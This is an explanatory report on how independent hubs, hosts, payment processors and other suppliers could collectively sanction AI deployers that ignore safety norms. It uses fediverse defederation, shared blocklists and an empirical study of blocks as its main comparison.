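# Collective sanctions against AI deployers who ignore safety norms, without a central authority

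## What would it mean to sanction an AI deployer when no one is in charge?

A collective sanction is a penalty that takes effect because several independent parties each impose it on the same target. The target may be a company, a volunteer group or a single person who runs an AI system in a way that others in the field consider unsafe. The penalty is usually a refusal to do business with the target. For example, a website may stop listing its models, a supplier may close its account, or a cloud company may stop renting it machines. Such refusals matter most where no regulator has the power or the will to act. An AI system typically reaches the public through a chain of separate businesses, often in several countries, and a law that binds one business may not apply to the next. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) traces that chain from the model through computing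 power and applications to deployment, and observes that no organisation controls all of it. Whether these businesses can sanction one another depends first on what each can withhold.

### The parties and the norm

An AI deployer is anyone who puts an AI system into use or offers it to others, whether or not they built the model inside it. The EU's AI Act uses a narrower definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. It defines a deployer as a person or body using a system under its own authority outside purely personal activity, and a firm that develops a system and markets it under its own name as a provider. Under the Act, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer and the company that sells it is a provider, while in the broader sense both are deployers. The broader sense suits peer sanctions because a hub or cloud company deciding whether to cut someone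 off mostly wants to know who is putting the system in front of people.

A developer trains or builds models. A host runs models or applications on its own machines for others. A model hub is a site where people publish and download models. One firm can have several of these roles. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) includes a map of the industry, developed from a 2024 workshop, that lists GitHub as a site that shares model components, Civitai as one that runs models for its users, and Hugging Face as one that does both.

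A safety norm is a shared expectation about safe conduct, written or unwritten, that peers hold a deployer to even where no law requires it. Some norms are already written down. For example, Srikumar and colleagues recommend that services running models online monitor how people use them, keep a channel open for incident reports and act against users who break the terms. Other norms are disputed within the field. Srikumar and colleagues also point out that licences forbidding harmful uses conflict with the open-source tradition of placing no limits on how others use shared software. A deployer can therefore violate the norms of one group of peers while following those of another.

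### How refusal differs from a fine

A party that refuses to deal with an AI deployer stops supplying it with something. The party's authority to do this comes from its own terms of service and its ordinary freedom to choose customers, which contract and competition law limit. By contrast, a fine takes money from an offender who has no choice about paying, and a court order, backed by the state's force, commands the offender to do something or to stop.

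The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this kind of enforcement "outcasting", which they define in Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011) as denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership. Their main example is the World Trade Organization, which has no police. When a member breaks the trade rules, the organisation's tribunal decides the dispute and then authorises the injured state to impose the penalty itself by withdrawing trade benefits in proportion to the harm. A companion essay, Opinio Juris' *Social Ostracism and Non-State Governance* (2011), applies the idea to non-state groups, whose members can enforce their own rules by withholding cooperation.

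Sanctions against AI deployers are much less orderly. No tribunal hears the case before a hub or a host acts, and nobody sets a proportionate penalty. But one of Hathaway and Shapiro's conclusions still applies, which is that a regime of this type can take away only the benefits it generates. A refusal hurts the target only to the extent that the target needs what the refuser supplied and can't get it elsewhere. A refusal also doesn't compensate anyone the deployer has already harmed.

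### Who can withhold what

The table lists the main ways to sanction a deployer. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines.

| Party | What it can withhold | What the target still has |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Listing, search visibility, downloads, the account itself | Its own copy of the model, and every copy that others have made |
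| Developer of a hosted model | API access, in part or altogether | Its own software, and the option of a rival's model |
| Host or cloud company | Machines, storage, bandwidth | Its files, and its customers if it moves quickly |
| Web operator | Answers to requests from the target's crawlers or AI agents | The rest of the web, and any data it has already collected |
| Payment processor | Card payments | Free services and other ways of taking money |
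| Peer deployers and researchers | Recognition, membership, joint work; they can also circulate warnings | Everything but its standing |

Most of these sanctions can vary in severity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the right to warn customers who may have broken its usage policy, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Srikumar and colleagues list a similar range of responses for hubs and hosts, including issuing warnings, demanding changes, reducing visibility in search and, in severe cases, reporting to the authorities.

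Developers often cut off customers' API access. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Over the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. Anthropic imposed these bans alone, and a banned customer can open an account with another developer the same afternoon. The sanction becomes collective only if the other developers also refuse the customer.

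Hubs have wide discretion over what they host but less control over copies already downloaded. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company may remove content at its sole discretion if it has a concern, and may end a user's access with or without cause. But it says it will not delete copies that other users have made, and anyone who publishes a model openly on the site grants every other user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to it. Delisting a model resembles what the AI Act calls a "withdrawal", which keeps a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, more than a "recall", which gets the system back from the people who have it or disables it. Srikumar and colleagues add that a hub enforces its rules through user logins, and so has more control over the people who upload models than over those who download them.

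Warnings take the least effort of any sanction, and sometimes they are a by-product of reporting a problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, reporting a model's page on the site opens a public discussion, where other hubs and hosts can read the complaint without any arrangement to share it.

### One authority, many parties, or one very large firm

"No one in charge" can describe different situations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments of AI agents (systems that plan and act over several steps) by the minimum common governance that binds the parties. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept a common set of rules, either negotiated among themselves or set by a mediator such as a marketplace.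 In *open environments*, there is no central governing body, and common rules exist only as far as participants choose to adopt them. The study does not cover cases in which the people behind an agent break rules they have agreed to, so it does not offer a theory of sanctions. Its tiers are still useful here because exclusion works differently in each.

When one authority decides for everyone, it can exclude a deployer with a single decision. A regulator can do this for a whole market, and a marketplace operator for everyone who trades there. The deployer knows whom to persuade. But if the authority gets it wrong, the mistake applies everywhere at once.

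In open environments, no party has the standing to order a shutdown or set rules for the rest, a condition Reid and colleagues call an "absence of convening authority". An organisation can still write a policy on whom its own agents will deal with, at what stakes and on what conditions they will withdraw, and it can share signs of trouble with other organisations. A collective sanction is then the sum of many such policies, and it will probably be slow and full of gaps. It also depends on the target staying recognisable. Reid and colleagues warn that where no one issues identities, an agent that has cheated can present itself as a different agent at the next encounter. A small deployer could try the same thing with a new company name. But one party's bad judgement does limited damage when the others remain free to disagree.

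A very large private firm does not fit neatly into any of the tiers. Its market is formally open, since anyone may start a rival hub. Yet *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the software people use to run models on their own computers, finds Hugging Face approaching an "obligatory passage point", because the company combines model hosting, file conversion and features that load models straight into other programs. For a small publisher of models, removal from such a site may feel much like a ban, although no law gave the firm that authority. If the firm keeps listing a model, refusals by five smaller hubs may have little effect. A collective sanction is therefore better measured by the share of the target's access that each refuser controls than by the number of refusals.

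### Two sources of ideas

The fediverse is a working example of many parties deciding independently. It is a network of separately run social media servers that exchange posts through a common protocol, and most of its community-run servers use free software called Mastodon. *Trust and Friction* (2025) explains that anyone can set up a server, though cost and technical difficulty lead many people to join an existing one. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) describes servers that answer only to their founders, with no central owner. If a user on another server breaks the rules, outsiders can report the post, but according to *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024), only the administrator of the user's home server can punish that user. If that administrator does nothing, the outsiders can defederate, which means blocking all communication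 between their server and the offending one. The block affects everyone on the offending server, including users who broke no rules. Many administrators also copy from shared blocklists of servers, which have spread widely on Mastodon according to *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025).

The theory that goes with this practice is polycentric governance, in which several decision centres are formally independent but take one another into account. Much of it comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities maintain rules for shared resources and identified principles for making those rules last. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the idea to advanced AI, where laboratories, investors, governments and the companies that use the systems each have a means of influence that the others lack. They acknowledge that agreements bind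 only those who sign them, and they think lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need legislation.

The fediverse is a useful comparison because its administrators face the same problem as a hub or a host. They cannot discipline users on other people's servers, they have no higher authority to appeal to, and they must decide from incomplete reports whether to cut off a whole organisation for the conduct of some of its people. They have made this decision publicly thousands of times, and researchers have been able to count the results.

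The comparison is weakest for models that can be copied. Blocking a defederated server takes effect at once and lasts as long as the block, because the server loses something it was continually receiving, but a downloaded model needs no connection to its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes models that customers reach only through an app or an API from "open-weight" models, whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer of an open-weight model can no longer monitor or limit the use of downloaded copies, revoke access to them or update their safeguards. Anyone with a copy can remove its safety features and pass it on. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when Civitai banned models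 of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users downloaded them and uploaded them again to Hugging Face.

A second difference is who benefits. An administrator who defederates from an abusive server protects their own users from it, whatever other administrators do. A cloud company has less reason to drop an unsafe AI deployer, because doing so may protect none of its own customers. The people harmed often have no dealings with either firm.

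How much the copying problem matters depends on the deployer. A hobbyist with a powerful computer and a saved copy of the weights is nearly out of reach. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* notes that weights are useful only together with loadable file formats, conversion scripts and the programs that run them. Even the hobbyist therefore needs other people's work, but much of that software is also free to copy. A business that serves thousands of people is more exposed, because it has to keep renting machines, moving data and taking payments. Srikumar and colleagues say it is unclear how many users would rather run a model in the cloud than on their own hardware. The more users prefer the cloud, the more hosts can achieve by refusing service.

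### An invented host

Fenmoor, a fictional company of six people, retrained an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses any request. It now offers the model to about 4,000 customers through a website and an API. Most of them write fiction or test the security of their own software, but some use the model to harass people and draft fraudulent messages. For three months victims and researchers have sent Fenmoor detailed reports, and it has answered none of them. The regulator in its home country has no rule that covers the case. The model's original developer can do little either, because it released the weights under a permissive licence. Such licences grant broad, unconditional rights, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that they leave hardly any legal room to restrict what others do with a model.

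Ten independent businesses serve Fenmoor. Two model hubs list its modified model, and two cloud companies rent it machines. The others are a domain registrar, a network that shields its website from attack, a payment processor, a site that stores its code, a directory of AI applications, and a service that routes customers' requests to whichever host is cheapest. Each sets its own terms and earns a little from Fenmoor.

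The ten might well disagree about what Fenmoor has done wrong. Some people defend serving a model without safeguards, including novelists and security researchers who find the usual refusals a nuisance. Ignoring three months of reports is harder to defend, so a sanction for that could attract more of the ten than a sanction for serving the model.

Their refusals would also have very different effects. If both hubs delist the model, Fenmoor loses publicity, but its paying customers notice nothing. If one cloud company drops it, the other takes the load. If both do, the service goes offline until Fenmoor finds a third, and the novelists lose access along with the fraudsters. The payment processor alone might do more damage than the two hubs and the directory together. Even if all ten refuse, Fenmoor still has the model weights on its own disks and can look for another supplier.

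## How do fediverse servers cut off a server that breaks their norms, and does it work?

Fenmoor's suppliers would each have to work out what refusing service involves, but fediverse administrators have standard tools for it. These tools change only what the administrator's own server accepts from outside. For *Findings Report*, Kissane and Kazemi (2024) interviewed the teams of 11 servers, most of them medium-sized. They found that the software gives administrators only one way to put pressure on another server, which is to threaten to cut it off, alone or together with other administrators.

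### What a block does

A Mastodon server normally accepts posts from any other server, and its administrator restricts servers that cause trouble. The milder restriction is a *limit*, also called silencing, which makes the other server's posts less visible but leaves existing connections between users in place. A *suspension* is full defederation, and Mastodon also deletes its records of the suspended server. Users on each server lose their followers on the other and stop following anyone there. Administrators can also take narrower measures, such as rejecting only images and other media or acting against a single account. However, they can issue formal warnings and freeze accounts only for users on their own server.

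The deleted follow links make a suspension hard to reverse. If the administrator later lifts it, the servers can exchange posts again, but people may have to find and follow one another again. According to The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023), Mastodon's chief technology officer, Renaud Chaput, planned for version 4.3 to include a notice listing the lost connections. Since that version came out in October 2024, Mastodon has notified users when their own server's block cuts their connections. Users on the blocked server still get no notice, so many of them won't know they have lost any connections.

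An administrator can also refuse every server that is not on an approved list. Mastodon (2019) added this option in version 3.0 and suggested it for a few schools that want a private network. The approach does not scale well. Jon Pincus, who advises a nonprofit for fediverse moderators, told Kissane and Kazemi that approving each request individually would be madness in a network of 20,000 servers. Most administrators therefore let unknown servers connect and block abusive ones afterwards, so some users usually encounter the abuse before a server is blocked.

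### Negotiation before a block

A moderator at Wandering Shop, a server with about 1,000 active users, told Kissane and Kazemi how the team escalates. If someone on another server posts something harmful, the moderators remove the post from their own server, and they limit or suspend the account if the person won't stop or is targeting people. When several accounts on one server cause trouble, the moderator writes to its administrator to ask what is going on and whether they can deal with it. The team considers limiting the whole server only if that fails. The moderator said the aim is to do the least that will stop the harm, not to punish anyone.

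These approaches often get no answer. Most of Kissane and Kazemi's interviewees said they never hear back from other administrators, while some said they hear back more often than not. This is partly because Mastodon has no dedicated channel between administrators, so they send direct messages, which are easy to miss, or look for an email address. The team at Hachyderm, another server, added contact instructions to its documentation after learning that other administrators had been trying to reach it without using its email address.

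One moderator interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* blocks servers whose administrators do not respond to a problem or are the problem themselves. But moderators on other servers cannot tell whether an administrator ignored a complaint or never saw it.

Teams often discuss a suspension among themselves first, because it cuts their own users' connections too. At one cooperative server, an administrator limited a controversial server and immediately opened a discussion with colleagues about whether to suspend it. The limit gave users some protection while the team decided, and it destroyed no follow links. Kissane and Kazemi found that many servers publish the names of the servers they block, but few write down what would lead them to defederate. The target of a complaint then has to guess what would satisfy the people complaining.

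Administrators also disagree about how much uniformity to demand. One at Woof.group said that some people on the fediverse want every server to enforce the same standards, and may think badly of anyone still in contact with a server that doesn't. Woof.group prefers to deal with individual people and conflicts. Blocking servers that refuse to block an offender can push them into joining a collective sanction, but it also spreads the quarrel to servers that had no part in it.

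Moderators block some servers without negotiating. Those interviewed by Kissane and Kazemi found it easy to block a server that exists to harass people or that produces only spam. The best-known server blocked this way is Gab, a social network with a large far-right following. In July 2019 it moved to a modified copy of Mastodon's software, which made it possible for its users to exchange posts with the rest of the fediverse. Mastodon's free licence lets anyone run and alter the software, so its developers could not take it back, just as the developer of an open-weight model cannot take back a downloaded copy.

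Many administrators blocked Gab instead, some before it had contacted any of their users, and the makers of several Mastodon phone apps blocked logins to Gab. Gab kept its machines, software and members, but it lost access to the members of the servers that blocked it, which was all those servers could withhold. A Wandering Shop moderator told Kissane and Kazemi that the server had immediately blocked Gab and Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

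### From separate blocks to a collective sanction

When one server suspends another, it protects only its own users, and the suspended server can still interact with thousands of others. The sanction becomes collective only if other administrators hear about the problem and suspend the server too, or let someone else make that decision for them.

Since version 3.0, released in October 2019, Mastodon has let administrators publish a list of the servers they block, with a comment on each, but most don't. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users and found public blocklists on 364 of them. Only 169 of these gave any reasons, most commonly spam (118 servers), harassment or trolling (85) and automated accounts (80). Larger servers were more likely to publish a list. Among those with 1,000 or more users,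 45% did, compared with 14% of those with fewer than 25.

Administrators also warn one another with the hashtag #FediBlock, which Marcia X, a fediverse moderator, created and a longtime user called Ginger made popular. Marcia X has described it as a tool that queer femmes made to draw attention to a sexual harasser. Anyone can post an accusation under the hashtag, and anyone who follows it can investigate and decide what to do. But investigating can take a long time. One administrator told Kissane and Kazemi about repeatedly spending a dozen hours or so on an accusation, working through deleted posts and vague references, only to find something fairly mild. That administrator's server now mostly ignores such calls unless the case is obvious.

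Copying a list takes far less time. In early 2023 Mastodon began letting administrators limit or suspend hundreds of servers at once by uploading a file, and several volunteers' lists spread widely that year. Subscribing to a list takes even less time, because software fetches and applies each new version. The program FediBlockHole does this for Mastodon, and GoToSocial, another type of fediverse server, has the function built in.

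Mastodon is also adding subscriptions to shared blocklists. Its *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026) promises them as part of a two-year programme, and its *Trunk tidbits April 2026* (2026) reports that the developers have begun implementing them. They are also adopting FIRES, which NLnet's *FediMod FIRES* describes as a protocol for sharing moderation recommendations. According to The Nexus of Privacy's *Compare and contrast*, FIRES keeps a log of how each recommendation has changed, so a subscriber can learn that a server has fixed its problems. Someone who copied a blocklist file two years ago probably won't find out.

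Each of these steps leaves less for the individual administrator to decide. Administrators who investigate a #FediBlock post each make their own judgment, even if some are careless, but when a hundred administrators subscribe to one list and never check it, the maintainer's decision cuts the target off from all hundred servers. None of the administrators in Kissane and Kazemi's interviews was wholly happy with shared lists. Some found a list useful for protecting a new server in its first months but didn't want to depend on one afterwards. Several instead wanted an inbox where they could see what servers they trust had done and accept or reject each block.

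### Who gets onto a shared list

A downloaded blocklist names each server and perhaps gives a word or two about why it is there. Gehl points out in *Fediverse Blocklists* that lists don't include their selection criteria, so subscribers have to look for these elsewhere. Many maintainers combine several servers' blocklists into a shared list, which includes only servers that appear on at least a set number or share of the source lists, called the consensus threshold. The table compares four such lists with Fediseer, a public catalogue of opinions about servers that has no threshold.

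| List or catalogue | Whose judgments count | What gets a server listed |
|---|---|---|
| Tier-0 | 27 servers that the maintainer, Seirdy, picked | At least 15 of the 27 block it, and so does Seirdy's own server |
| Garden Fence | Reference servers, unnamed since September 2024 | The reference servers widely block it, and so does the server sunny.garden |
| The Bad Space | Servers that moderate actively against racism, transphobia and similar abuse | At least two of them have acted against it |
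| CARIAD | Large, established Mastodon servers | 51%, 66% or 80% of them block it, depending on the version |
| Fediseer | Any server that an existing participant vouches for | No fixed rule; users choose whose opinions to count |

Seirdy (2023), in *My Fediverse blocklists*, gives the fullest account of how such a list comes about. Seirdy is the online name of a fediverse moderator, whose Tier-0 list has more than 350 entries. (*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* gives the rule correctly in its text as at least 15 of 27, but a table in the same paper has the sign the wrong way round.)

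The threshold has exceptions. Seirdy may add a server with ten votes after a further review. Five votes can be enough if the people who run the server also run one already on the list and other administrators approve. Seirdy can immediately add a server that puts others in serious danger, for example by exposing people's private details with the staff's approval. After consulting other administrators, Seirdy also left out fewer than ten servers that had enough votes. These were typically badly run or unpopular but posed no major safety risk.

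Tier-0 can include only servers that Seirdy's own server blocks, however many votes they have, and Seirdy has a good argument for this rule. If votes alone decided the list, servers that import it would block each listed server, their blocks would count as new votes, and the listed server might never get off. Under Seirdy's rule, a listed server needs to convince only Seirdy to be removed. Seirdy also raised the threshold from a simple majority to 15 votes because some of the 27 servers had imported much of Tier-0 or of one another's lists, so 15 votes could represent fewer than 15 independent judgments.

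Garden Fence works similarly, using other servers' blocks to narrow the blocklist of one server, sunny.garden. At one time it required agreement from six of seven sources, which produced 136 entries. It stopped naming its reference servers mainly because it had become so hard to find suitable ones willing to be named. Seirdy doesn't name sources either, and wants any blame for Tier-0 to fall on its maintainer. Withholding the names spares the source servers some trouble, but it means subscribers can't check whether the sources are independent.

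A low threshold for listing a server can still be strict if the sources are few and careful. The Bad Space lists a server once two of its sources have silenced or suspended it. According to the project's *About* page, these sources are servers that share a commitment to protecting marginalised people and have agreed to let the project read their blocklists. Each entry shows how many sources have silenced or suspended the server and an overall "heat rating", so that an administrator can distinguish a server that only two sources have acted against from one that all of them have cut off.

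IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, bases its CARIAD list on a broader group, a set of Mastodon servers that together hold about half of all Mastodon accounts. Each source must have run for at least six months, must already block some servers and must not appear on an IFTAS list itself. Every source counts equally, and someone at IFTAS reviews each entry before publication. IFTAS acknowledges that large servers tend to prefer keeping connections open, so the list omits many servers that a more exposed community would want to block. CARIAD originally had a single agreement threshold of 51%. In 2026 IFTAS replaced it with versions at 51, 66 and 80%, so subscribers now choose how much agreement they want. It also combined the 51% version with its two other lists in one file for subscribers who want wide coverage.

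The choice of threshold matters because administrators rarely agree on which servers to block. When IFTAS described its method, no server was on the blocklists of all its sources, and fewer than a tenth of the servers blocked by at least one source were on more than half of the lists. A 51% rule therefore discards the rest and keeps mostly the notorious cases. An AI deployer whose conduct divides its peers, as Fenmoor's unrestricted model would, could easily stay below any such threshold.

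Fediseer allows for that kind of disagreement. It began as a defence against spam on Lemmy, a type of fediverse server for discussion forums. To join, a server needs a *guarantee* from an existing participant, which creates what the project calls a chain of trust. Participants can give another server an *endorsement*, which is a favourable opinion, or a *censure*, which is an unfavourable one. Both are openly subjective. Participants can also register a *hesitation*, a milder censure, and attach reasons and evidence. Fediseer doesn't block servers itself, but an administrator can choose some reference servers, retrieve the censures they have issued and turn these into a blocklist.

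Participants can therefore disagree about the same server. The Nexus of Privacy gives the example of berserker.town, which some participants endorsed for its active moderators and others censured for harassment and transphobia. An administrator who relied on lemmy.blahaj.zone would have seen a censure, while one who relied on qoto.org would have seen an endorsement. The catalogue lets people with different norms share one set of records, but for the same reason it is less likely to get them to act together.

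### Three weeks of warnings

A threshold sets how many parties must agree, but it doesn't ensure that the target gets a chance to fix the problem first. Servers do get warnings before they are added to another IFTAS list, the *Abandoned and Unmanaged Domain (AUD) Denylist*. It covers servers that spread spam, typically because nobody maintains them any more.

IFTAS first reports the spam accounts to the server and waits a week to see whether anyone removes them. If nothing happens, it contacts the administrator through the network. After another week, it sends an email if it can find a public address and, where appropriate, tries the contact details in the domain's registration. If a third week passes without an answer or any improvement, the server goes to review, so the process takes at least 22 days. IFTAS may recommend only a limit if real people still use the server, and it reserves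 suspension for servers where most of the content comes from bots. This spares users who broke no rule some of the harm.

Getting off the list is free but difficult. An appeal must come from an administrator's email address that the server displays publicly, so a server that shows none cannot appeal. A server without public contact details may also get less than the full three weeks of warning. IFTAS lists only servers that it thinks it is highly unlikely ever to remove.

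Still, a timetable like this suits cases of neglect, because outsiders can check whether the spam is still there. Most of the timetable would also work with an AI deployer that ignores reports of abuse. It would help less in a dispute over whether a model should have safeguards at all, because reminders don't settle a disagreement about the norm.

### What happened after 214 blocks

In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Carl Colglazier, Nathan TeBlunthuis and Aaron Shaw measured how defederation affects users on both sides. In 2021 and 2022 they used a program to collect public posts and published blocklists daily from servers running Mastodon or the similar Pleroma. They dated each block to the day a server first appeared on another's list. From 7,445 recorded blocks, they kept 214 that they could date properly and that had separated people who were previously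 in contact.

The sample contains 258 accounts on 71 blocked servers and 150 accounts on 52 servers that did the blocking. In the 91 days before the block, each account had posted at least ten times and replied to somebody on the other side. The researchers matched each account with one that had not gone through a block, based on number of posts, recent posts, replies, the number of other servers the account had replied to, and the size of its home server.

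They then applied a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the affected accounts after the block and subtracts the change in their matched controls over the same weeks:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (controls after − controls before)

The subtraction is necessary because people post less over time for many reasons, and activity in this sample fell somewhat in every group. The result measures the effect of the block only if activity in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. The trends before the blocks were consistent with that but can't prove it.

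Activity on the blocked servers dropped quickly. The median account made 18.5 posts in the week before the block and 13 in the week after, while the median control account stayed at 20.5. In the researchers' statistical model, an account with typical activity went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, a fall of 21% (uncertainty range about 11% to 31%), while its matched control made 22.8 after the block.

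The blocking servers showed no detectable loss of activity. Over the full 91 days, their median account posted 10.7% less than before, compared with 11.1% less for its control. This should reassure administrators who fear driving their own users away, but the sample of 150 accounts is too small to rule out a moderate loss. The model's range for these servers runs from a 22% loss to a 7% gain. Administrators also have less to lose than AI hosts, since most community servers don't depend on the blocked party for income.

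The researchers checked whether people behaved better after the blocks by scoring posts with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to come across as rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The scores did not measurably change on either side, so there was no visible improvement or backlash after the blocks.

These results describe a sanction that protects users on the blocking servers and does some harm to the blocked server, but does not reform it. Users are protected because posts from a suspended server no longer reach them, though the study did not measure how much abuse the blocking servers had been receiving. The harm is lost activity, and it affected anyone who had talked with users on the other side of the block, whether or not they had broken a rule.

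Reform didn't follow, partly because the software doesn't notify users on a blocked server of the block or the reason for it. The person whose posts led to the block may never find out. Their administrator could tell them to stop, but the block doesn't oblige the administrator to do so. Users can also keep posting to their own server and to every other server that still accepts their posts.

However, the study's design may hide some reform. The researchers left out 1,347 blocks that disappeared from the public record within 92 days. If an administrator suspended a server, saw it improve and lifted the suspension a month later, that success would not be in the data. The study also covers only public posts and only servers that publish their blocklists. Perspective may miss the kinds of misconduct that fediverse administrators care about, and it was not built to measure spam, the most common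 reason they give for blocking. The researchers also could not tell whether people who posted less had lost interest or moved to another server.

The researchers excluded any account that had been through blocks on more than one day, with good reason, since overlapping blocks would have blurred the estimate. This is the most important limit for the question of collective sanctions, because a sanction that builds up as one administrator after another joins in consists of blocks on many different days. The 21% fall is roughly what a server's users can expect from a single block, and it may be a poor guide to what happened to Gab.

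## How do shared blocklists go wrong or get abused?

If one administrator blocks the wrong server, the mistake affects only the people on those two servers. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* reports a moderator's view that such a mistake is not the end of the world, because somebody will ask why a friend has disappeared and the moderator can look into it. A mistake on a shared list is harder to notice and undo, because every server that uses the list repeats it.

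Gehl, who runs fediverse servers as part of his research, traces these difficulties to three properties of lists in general. A list doesn't contain the criteria its compiler used, its entries are all-or-nothing, and it can grow and spread indefinitely. He found that compilers of fediverse blocklists are well aware of these problems and have tried to compensate for them.

They supply the missing criteria in long documents explaining how a server gets onto the list, and IFTAS also publishes audit logs. But an administrator who doubts a particular entry needs the evidence for it, which is much scarcer. Only about one in eleven of the Mastodon servers studied in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* published a blocklist that gave any reasons.

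Moderators have some good reasons to keep evidence private. Seirdy has recorded reasons and evidence for every new entry on one large blocklist since early 2023 and shares the file with several people, but considers publishing it too risky. *Addressing Moderation Concerns* (2023), a statement by the moderators of Tech.LGBT, a server for LGBTQ+ people interested in technology, describes spending ten times as much energy on justifying a decision as on making it, while hostile readers scrutinized every word. The moderators admit that because they stay silent, users can't check whether moderation has improved.

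Compilers make blocklists less all-or-nothing by publishing several versions. The Bad Space uses heat ratings, IFTAS uses thresholds, and Oliphant, who made one of the earliest shared lists, sorted servers into tiers. Jaz-Michael King, the founder of IFTAS, still told Gehl that blocklists are "a terrible tool" and compared them to a hammer. A subscriber who picks a milder version blocks fewer servers, but each server is still either listed or not.

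Appeals and retractions are the main checks on a blocklist's growth. When an administrator appeals to The Bad Space, its members interview the administrator and then vote. Oliphant expects a listed server to make amends with the servers that block it. For example, if eight of ten sources block a server and one lifts its block, the server drops to a milder tier. Oliphant told Gehl that few servers try this and many double down instead. Oliphant's procedure assumes that the server did something wrong. An innocent server has no amends to make but still has to persuade the servers that block it, one at a time.

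### An honest error at The Bad Space

In mid-September 2023, a software bug made The Bad Space list servers that only one of its sources had acted against, instead of the required two. The fullest account is thenexus.today's *It's possible to talk about The Bad Space without being racist*, whose author supports the project. Dozens of servers were listed by mistake, including tech.lgbt and a server that trans women run for trans people. One source had limited the trans women's server over "unfortunate branding", but The Bad Space did not yet show whether a source had limited or suspended a server.

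*Breaking the law of silence about the mental health crisis*, a post on a discussion forum, gives a much larger figure. It quotes an unnamed person from the Nivenly Foundation, which had funded a related project, as saying that the software blocked about 80% of the fediverse because it included every server on any source's list, instead of only those on several lists. That describes the same bug, but the figure looks too high. The fediverse had about 24,000 servers, so the sources would have had to act against more than 19,000 of them. The figure may refer to users rather than servers, since a few very large servers hold many of the users. According to thenexus.today, nobody was using the catalogue as a blocklist at the time, so the bug itself cut nobody off.

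Ro, the developer, quickly acknowledged the bug and released a fix about a week later. Another administrator contacted the source that had limited the trans women's server and resolved the matter, and The Bad Space stopped using that source. The site then began showing how many sources had acted against each server and what they had done.

At first nobody knew that the listings were a mistake. Other trans- and queer-friendly servers were in the catalogue too, and many people remembered how Twitter blocklists had affected trans users. Some critics called The Bad Space "pure concentrated transphobia", and one, replying to Tech.LGBT (2023), argued that harm to trans people amounted to bigotry whether or not Ro intended it. Some also worried about Ro's August proposal for safety tools that would initially use data only from The Bad Space, because the catalogue might then become a default for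 the whole network. thenexus.today considers that outcome impossible, since the catalogue lists mastodon.social, which Mastodon's own developers run. But it concedes that many entries had no description and that a listed server had no obvious way to appeal.

Defenders saw an attack on a tool that a Black developer had built with trans and queer collaborators to help people protect themselves. Ro had helped to run Play Vicious, a Black-led server that suffered severe harassment until it closed in 2020. After the bug, he received a great deal of racist abuse, and unknown attackers flooded The Bad Space and his own site with traffic. He stepped back, and the foundation put the safety tools on hold. thenexus.today also objects to describing the dispute as one between trans people and Black people, because this leaves out Black trans people. Most of the public commenters its author saw supported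 Ro but agreed that the catalogue needed work.

A Tech.LGBT moderator had made matters worse with a public post about The Bad Space. In an October 2023 retrospective quoted by thenexus.today, the server's moderators conceded that their colleague had written in "unfettered panic", left out critical details and "unwittingly provided additional credibility" to the racist harassment. They then had to correct the retrospective too, removing unverified speculation about the bug. One reader complained that the retrospective also left out real transphobia in the dispute.

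Meanwhile another server, mastodon.art, had used #FediBlock to call on others to block tech.lgbt. It objected to how tech.lgbt's moderators had handled racism and the dispute itself, not to the faulty entry. The entry had cut nobody off and the developer had corrected it, but it still helped start a quarrel that led to calls for real blocks within weeks.

### Bias in who compiles

Even after the fix, the critics' main question was hard to answer. Showing that a list is biased against trans people requires knowing what share of all servers trans people run, and thenexus.today's *Blocklists in the fediverse* points out that no census exists. Testing for racial bias is just as hard, because much of the racism on the network comes from large, mostly white-run servers. A list that omits them could be biased against Black users, but including them will make the list look harsh toward white-run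 servers.

Some compilers state their own biases. Garden Fence acknowledges favouring English-language sources, and IFTAS says its CARIAD list leans towards Global North perspectives. Such biases can leave out servers that should be listed as easily as they can add servers that should not be. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* reports that an experienced fediverse writer said CARIAD would not protect Black, Asian and trans communities. Another participant felt that some administrators block servers for arbitrary reasons, such as using a different language.

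The moderators at Tech.LGBT ran into the language problem. As Japanese users joined the server, reports arrived accusing some of them of belonging to a group that defended paedophilia. The moderators, who spoke mostly English, nearly made several mistakes. They then stopped processing these reports until a Japanese speaker could help. An automated list would not pause like this unless its compiler designed it to.

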